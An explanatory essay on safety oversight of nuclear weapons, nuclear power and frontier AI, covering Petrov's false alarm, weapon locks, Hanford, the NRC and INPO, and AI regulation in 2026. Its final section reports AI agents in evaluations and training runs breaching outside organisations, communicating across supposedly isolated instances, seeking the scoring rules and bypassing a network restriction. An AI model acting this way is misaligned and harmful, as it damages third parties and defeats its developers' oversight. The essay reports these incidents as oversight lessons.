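Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and his superiors needed part of that time to decide on a response.

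Petrov reported a false alarm about five minutes after the first warning. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars couldn't yet confirm his judgement, because any missiles would still have been below their horizon, but minutes later the radars detected nothing.

Soviet engineers had placed the satellites to view American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like rocket flames. The Soviet military later cross-checked these readings against a satellite in a different orbit.

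The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, and many of the details come from Petrov's recollections. It's uncertain what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack, since other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide how to respond.

### Locks and safety switches

Warning systems can mislead commanders, and weapons can go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, some guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO's commands. These devices keep part of a weapon's arming circuit disconnected until someone enters a code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief with ten attempts at a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance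 of guessing it.

Many officers resisted the locks because a weapon might be useless if its lock broke or an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the code. The Navy's missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from headquarters until the 1990s, partly because submarines could lose contact in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that SAC set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the codes pointless. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014.

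Protection against accidents needs different equipment. From the 1970s, designers put a "strong link" in the firing circuit, a switch that closes only when it receives a pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They paired it with a "weak link", a component the bomb needs in order to work, which fails early in a fire and makes the bomb harmless before the strong link fails. This is a fail-safe design, like the relay in a metro's track circuit.

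Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, spent years pressing for these devices to be added to older weapons. The Air Force and the Pentagon were reluctant to pay for the work when they wanted new weapons. Until 1990, bombers stood ready with older missiles that lacked the devices.

### High reliability or hidden near misses?

No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and nobody has launched one without authority. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley argued that some organisations run dangerous technology with remarkably few failures. They said the leaders of these organisations put safety first, install backup systems, train constantly and learn from mistakes. La Porte's group studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, but their account seemed to fit America's nuclear forces too.

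Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested that idea in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in systems that leave little time to intervene and whose parts interact in unexpected ways. Sagan added that an organisation's members have careers and budgets to protect, so they may blame an operator for a design fault or keep a near miss secret, which prevents others from learning from it.

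On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey warned NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The alarm was false, and occurred because a test tape was running on their equipment just as a satellite came over the horizon. Test data caused another false alarm at NORAD 17 years later, which is strong evidence for Sagan's view that nuclear forces learned slowly.

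Hart and Goldwater's findings also support him. NORAD kept no records of false warnings from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so it couldn't have spotted a trend. GAO had published three critical reports on the warning system since 1978, but some of its recommendations, such as a reliable power supply, were still outstanding in 1981. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, reported that false events were still occurring. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that five programmes to modernise the system had no phase in operation after almost eight years of work.

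Secrecy was greatest for accidents with the weapons themselves. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several of its arming steps on the way down. A Sandia engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The public didn't see his report until 2013.

The safeguards did eventually work, which supports the case for reliability. The switch at Goldsboro held, and officers dismissed each of the three false alarms within minutes, using independent sensors in two cases. NORAD also fixed the specific faults. La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that his group had described how organisations achieve unusually good results and had never claimed that they could prevent every accident.

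But the clean record cannot prove that the risks are as low as the military aims for. Since 1968 its standard has been that an accident should have no more than a one in a million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None set off a nuclear explosion, but by the rule of three the chance could still be as high as about 9 per cent per accident. Showing from accidents alone that weapons meet the standard would take three million accidents without a nuclear explosion, so engineers rely on analysis and tests of components. None of the 147 evaluations of possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 wrongly led to a missile attack conference, but the chance could still have been as high as about 2 per cent per evaluation, or roughly two such errors a year.

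Sagan is therefore more convincing about learning than about the overall level of risk, which nobody can measure. Private firms also hide safety failures, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian. But California could demand the full video and suspend Cruise's permits, and no outsider had similar power over SAC.

### Hanford

Hanford produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for American weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission set Hanford's production targets and also judged whether the site's operations were safe. When Congress gave commercial reactors a separate regulator in the 1970s, it left the weapons plants to regulate themselves, eventually under the Department of Energy (DOE).

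Between 1944 and the early 1950s, Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with fewer than 30 from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. Most of Hanford's iodine escaped before the plant had good filters, but in December 1949 officials deliberately released about 8,000 curies to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They didn't tell people living nearby, who learned of it when the Department of Energy made old documents public in 1986. A later study of 3,440 people exposed as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, although the doses were hard to reconstruct.

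The waste is the more lasting problem. The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster* reported in June 2026 that 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste remained in underground tanks, most of them prone to leaking. A plant that turns waste into glass began work in October 2025, 23 years after construction started, and treated 30,000 gallons in its best month. At that rate, it would need more than 150 years to treat a volume equal to what is in the tanks, though it should speed up when both melters can run together. Cary's *Hanford whistleblower lawsuit alleges time card fraud, other issues were buried* reports that the clean-up costs more than $3 billion a year.

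Workers have also struggled to get compensation. From 2023 to mid-2026, 102 filed new illness claims. Washington state approved 75 per cent, and DOE appealed all but seven of those decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers*. Appeals authorities sided with the workers in nearly nine out of ten of the cases DOE contested.

In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, the need for approval restrains public managers. It offered little protection at Hanford, because the officials who gave approval wanted plutonium, and secrecy kept neighbours from objecting.

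### An outside board that can only advise

The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which, like the Chernobyl reactor, used graphite and had no full containment building. DOE shut it down in January 1987. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes how protests by workers and residents, and revelations of reckless operations across the weapons plants, pushed Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

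The board has five seats and about 130 employees. It can inspect plants, investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot fine DOE or close a building. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law, which describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator". The secretary must answer a formal recommendation publicly but can reject it, as DOE did with one about tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The board's influence therefore depends on access to information and publicity.

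Both have weakened. The board lost its quorum of three in January 2025 and has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since that October, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, only informal advice that doesn't require a public answer. An August report in the Seattle Times, quoted in *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch, said Lee was still the only member.

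In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that it had no refusals of access to report. In March 2026 senior Department of Energy officials claimed in a memorandum that the department could refuse access to anything it judged outside the board's jurisdiction. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected that the law guarantees it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The only exceptions are for individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the access for their duties.

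By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. DOE had withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart warheads. The board also had to abandon a review of the plant's electrical testers, which could send stray current into a nuclear explosive device if they were faulty.

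DOE argued that some of the documents were internal or dealt with non-nuclear work. That may be true of some of them, but under this arrangement DOE decides what the board overseeing it can see.

DOE is also loosening its own rules while weapons production increases. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. DOE describes this as a move from checking procedures to judging performance. In November, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened safety protections and injury reporting.

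Savannah River Site Watch also reported that a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory on 28 October released radioactive material, and that the board had earlier warned about fire suppression there. In late November, the board still lacked full access to information about the Nevada site where the government carries out underground plutonium experiments, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

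## Nuclear power: one industry that has tried all three models

Nuclear power in the United States began as a state monopoly under the 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Commission, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Public bodies, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), could apply for the same licences. Private and public owners have therefore run similar reactors under the same safety regulator for decades.

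At first that regulator also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Congress ended the conflict in 1974 by abolishing the Commission. Promotion and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE), and civilian safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five commissioners, and only they can issue a reactor licence, as Stein explains in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*.

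### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods stop this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Several independent sensors measure each important condition, such as power, pressure and water level. If enough of the sensors for one condition, usually two out of three or four, pass a limit, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. Engineers call this a scram. The design is fail-safe, like a metro's track circuit, because a power failure also drops the rods.

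A scram stops the chain reaction but not all of the heat. Radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, and about 0.5 per cent a day later. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, that 0.5 per cent is enough to boil away some 500 tonnes of water a day. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt.

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the privately owned Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a signal to shut the reactor down, but neither of its two breakers opened. The operators noticed and shut it down by hand less than half a minute later. The reactor was at only about 12 per cent of full power, which gave them more time than they would have had in normal operation.

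Either breaker alone could have stopped the reactor. If each failed once in 1,000 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. But they were the same model and had been poorly maintained in the same way, so the same latch stuck in both. The manual switch worked because it also powered a second release mechanism. Investigators then found that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, and that nobody had noticed because the operators had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment.

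The NRC fined the owner $850,000 and told plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to the second mechanism too.

The operators performed worse than the machinery in the accident at Three Mile Island, a private plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut down correctly, but a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators misread the water level and reduced the flow from the pumps, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped.

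### Inspectors and insurers

The NRC stationed its first resident inspectors at reactors in 1978, and each operating site now normally has at least two. Like the resident examiners at large banks, they are there every day, watching tests, repairs and the control room. The industry pays for most of this, because the law requires the agency to recover about 100 per cent of its budget from fees, apart from some excluded costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). But the inspectors are federal employees, so a plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Boeing employs the engineers who make findings for the FAA.

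Liability works differently from ordinary insurance. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe accident, and companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set one. An owner now buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors, made up of 94 in operation and one closed unit at San Onofre in California. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the total for one accident:

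$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5 per cent surcharge could add about $750 million, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. The cover is far larger than the roughly $660 million that Dubin and Rothwell (1987) reported in *Preparing for the Improbable*, but it limits what an owner can lose through claims. The owner of the damaged reactor also pays the same $158 million as the owner of the best-run plant in the country. The scheme therefore gives companies much more reason to worry about each other's safety than to spend money on their own.

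Insurance against damage to the plant itself gives owners a stronger reason to care how other plants are run. Most American plants buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities it covers. After a large loss, the company can demand extra payments from all its members, so they have a reason to exclude a badly run plant or charge its owner more.

### The industry's own inspectorate

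After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every American utility with a reactor in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980. Five years later INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. It accredits training programmes, shares information about faults and helps plants with recurring problems. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, also inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5.

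INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. It puts pressure on companies by revealing its grades to the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting, where the head of a poorly rated plant must face others who could suffer from an accident there. The mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which makes plant staff more willing to discuss faults but prevents outsiders from checking whether it grades honestly.

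The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 INPO wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's senior managers, and the company's president and chief executive soon left. INPO probably helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

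### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

David and colleagues tested whether plants became more reliable after Three Mile Island. They followed 47 reactors that were running before 1976 through 5,349 periods of operation, each lasting from a restart to the next outage. More than 70 per cent of unplanned outages began with a scram. A scram is a safeguard, but at high power it also puts severe stress on equipment, and each scram is another occasion on which the shutdown system could fail, as it did at Salem.

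A simple count would reward a plant for being closed, since a reactor that isn't running can't shut down unexpectedly. The researchers instead estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of operation:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx)

Here *t* is the time since the restart and h₀(t) is a baseline risk common to all the plants. The term *a* differs for each plant in each period, and *x* stands for other influences, such as the time since refuelling.

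| Period | Average run before any outage | Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | 1 | |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 |

The risk had almost halved by the last period, and most of the improvement came at plants that had started with a high risk. Training also expanded. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants rose by only 66 per cent.

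The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both increased their efforts at the same time and all American plants were subject to both. Some of the worst plants might also have improved without either organization, because a run of unusually bad years rarely lasts.

Some dangers also don't cause shutdowns. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a private plant in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The company had neglected an expensive inspection, as Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model would predict of a private owner. NRC staff had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

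### The Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA is a federal corporation that generates power for much of the American South. On 22 March 1975, a worker at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for the main emergency cooling systems of Unit 1.

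Operators shut down both running reactors by hand. They kept the core of Unit 1 covered with water by lowering the pressure and using pumps not designed for emergency cooling. Several backup systems failed together because their cables ran through the same space, much as both breakers at Salem failed because of a shared fault. TVA workers had used candles for this job before and had put out smaller fires, so the danger was already known. The NRC, which was two months old at the time of the fire, later required all plants to keep the cables of backup systems further apart or protect them from fire.

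By September 1985 TVA had shut all five of its operating reactors amid doubts about whether they met their licence conditions. Thousands of employees were also raising concerns about its nuclear work. TVA could not restart the reactors without the NRC's approval. The first returned to service in 1988, and Browns Ferry 1 did not run again until 2007.

TVA avoided environmental law at its Tellico Dam, which supported Wilson and Rachal's doubts about public agencies regulating one another, but it found nuclear licensing harder to avoid. A closed reactor can't restart until the NRC approves, and every month of delay costs the operator money, so the NRC doesn't have to win a court case or collect a fine. The NRC used the same power against Peach Bottom, a privately owned plant.

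TVA's record was poor, but it doesn't show how public owners perform in general. Public bodies owned six of the 47 reactors that David and colleagues studied.

| Public reactor | Owner | Risk in 1976–79 | Risk in 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1 | TVA | 1.83 | Did not run |
| Browns Ferry 2 | TVA | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| FitzPatrick | New York Power Authority | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| Rancho Seco | Sacramento Municipal Utility District | 1.15 | 0.68 |
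| Fort Calhoun | Omaha Public Power District | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Cooper | Nebraska Public Power District | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On the same scale, where 1 is the average for all 47 plants in 1976–79, the public reactors averaged 1.09 in the first period and 0.48 in the last, compared with 1 and 0.51 for all the plants. Public ownership made no visible difference to the risk of an unplanned outage, although six reactors are too few to reveal a small difference. The comparison also makes TVA look better than it was, because the measure leaves out the years when its reactors weren't fit to run.

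### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet state designed, owned and operated the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine. On 26 April 1986 its staff ran a test on Unit 4 with the reactor unstable and several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor exploded. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction in part of the core as the rods went in. Soviet specialists had seen this effect in tests at another plant in 1983, but Chernobyl's operators didn't know how dangerous it was. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer.

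The Soviet Union had a nuclear safety regulator, but it depended on the same government that wanted the electricity and had little power to stop a reactor. Secrecy made this worse, as it did at Hanford.

A private company, Tokyo Electric Power, owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, during the earthquake of 11 March 2011. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the emergency generators, cooling failed, and all three cores melted. In 2008 the company's engineers had estimated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but managers put off building defences.

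When the Fukushima accident happened, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the industry had captured the regulator. A different private company ran the Onagawa plant under the same regulator. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but stood on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Weak regulation made the accident more likely, but the decisions of Fukushima's operator also mattered.

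The American liability limit is low compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident. In 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion. Roughly $60 billion of that was compensation, about four times what the Price-Anderson Act would provide.

### What happened when utilities sold their reactors

The best statistical evidence on private owners' incentives comes from the United States. Until the late 1990s, state regulators set the prices that most private utilities charged and let the utilities recover their costs. Many states then opened the market to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

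Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that utilities kept. She found reductions in fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which should have given them more chances to go wrong. She suggests that market prices gave owners a new reason to prevent faults. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, Picker's summary of research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000, so a three-day shutdown would cost about $8.6 million. Under price regulation, customers had paid for much of that loss.

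Private owners have a financial reason to prevent failures that also stop production. But they can save money by skipping work on a danger that may not appear for 20 years, such as a rare tsunami, because the plant can keep running in the meantime.

Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the result in their 2019 paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They used the same comparison between sold and unsold reactors and concentrated on unplanned emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety. After their corrections, the effect was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, a short reply in the same journal.

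A result that depends on two years is fragile, partly because the yearly counts are small. If each of the 48 sold reactors averaged 0.7 emergency shutdowns a year, the group would have about 34 in a typical year, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 22 to 45. Two years with few shutdowns by chance could therefore look like a real improvement.

The sold and unsold reactors also differed before the sales. Utilities sold every reactor in the Northeast and hardly any in the South. Several of the reactors they sold, including those at Salem, had been out of service for a year or more in the 1990s while their owners dealt with safety problems. Those reactors might have improved without being sold. Together, the studies give no sign that selling reactors made them less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weak.

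Neither study provides much evidence about public ownership, because most of the sellers were already private. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) defines these sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. In more than 20 cases, the reactor only moved to another company in the same group. The main publicly owned exceptions were Indian Point 3 and FitzPatrick, which the New York Power Authority sold to Entergy, a private company, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Transfer of Operating Licenses for Indian Point 3 and FitzPatrick* (2000). Two reactors are too few for a statistical comparison. The sales mainly tested the removal of price regulation while the safety regulator stayed the same.

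Evidence from other countries doesn't fill the gap. Benson found that the effect of opening electricity markets on reactors' reliability varied widely between countries and was clearest in the United States and Canada. Counts of safety incidents are harder to compare, because they depend on what operators choose to report. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French reactors, whose operator is state-owned, made managers report more of the required events but did not make them take more care. A country with better monitoring could therefore appear less safe.

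### The NRC since 2025

The American regulator has changed a great deal since these studies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit regulations to the White House before finalizing them. In June he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. According to Stein, an official from the administration's cost-cutting team then reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs that DOE had already approved.

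Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government and that its independence from industry matters more. That is a fair description of the law. But DOE promotes nuclear power, so if the NRC automatically accepted DOE's approvals, it would undo much of what Congress did in 1974.

A second order, in May 2025, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. It allowed nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The 18-month deadline passed in November 2026 with the largest rule unfinished.

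| Date in 2026 | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March | A new, optional route to a licence that relies more on estimates of accident risk | Final |
| July | A 553-page overhaul of how the NRC licenses and oversees reactors | Proposed |
| October | Applicants can reuse test data from DOE and military reactor projects | Final |
| November | Strict deadlines for hearings on disputed licences | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |

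The March rule also drops a proposed requirement for operators to keep public radiation doses from plant releases "as low as is reasonably achievable" (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The NRC replied that its general radiation standards were sufficient. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would review the final version of the July overhaul around the end of the year or in early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

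The agency gave way on some points. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the November rule leaves out a proposed limit on which non-lawyers can represent people at hearings. The NRC insists that under the October rule it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed.

The NRC may not have the staff to do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people, and that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. The FAA had too few experienced engineers to follow the changes to the 737 MAX, and new reactor designs could put the NRC in a similar position.

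Slow licensing can keep newer and possibly safer reactors from replacing older ones. But *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. The longer reviews may have found more faults, or those plants may have been safer for reasons not captured in the data. Faster reviews could also weaken one of the conditions behind Hausman's finding. She warned that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants and might not hold if safety rules became less strict.

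## Frontier AI: private developers under laws, auditors and voluntary commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI own their models and largely decide when to train, release or withdraw them. No American regulator licenses frontier AI developers, stations inspectors in their offices or has to approve a model before release. As of December 2026, the five companies are subject to a European law that gives regulators strong enforcement powers and to American state laws that mostly require disclosure. They have also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

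### What Europe can require

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

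The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can make the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act largely excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That gap matters because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents in companies' own training runs and evaluations.

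### What the states can require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and will have 72 hours in New York.

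*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California will also start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum European fine for a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in by an AI agent that hurts nobody may therefore not be reportable.

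| Rules | Who inspects | Who pays | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission for its own tests, the developer for the rest | The Commission, within the EU |
| California | The developer, with designated verifiers to come | The developer for its own tests | The developer |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer, which reports to the state | The developer | The developer |
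| Illinois, when in force | Independent auditors | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor | The developer | The developer |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack outside systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A board committee receives the reports and sees that managers fix any problems.

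Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CP24, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It also specifies no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty, so the accord depends on the signatories' concern for their reputations.

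The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on some, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies must settle the standards, and the boards may review compliance with standards that are only days old. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", but missing a deadline still carries no penalty.

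The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He used to chair the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

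The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of three risks: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. So far its job is to advise and coordinate.

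Two other federal measures also stop short of regulating developers. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. The task force's founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, mostly concerns foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse the technology.

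### Agents that reached outside systems

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

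METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly seeking information on how the evaluation's scoring worked.

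OpenAI ran these agents and could have shut them down. But it took nine days from the start of the attack to realise they were responsible, and by then the victim had gone public. Cruise, by comparison, knew within a day that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it took place. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta has also disclosed an incident, according to Mascellino.

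OpenAI itself disclosed that on 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

Several pauses followed. OpenAI halted the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other work in which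 its most capable models use tools. It later shelved a model planned for October that hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

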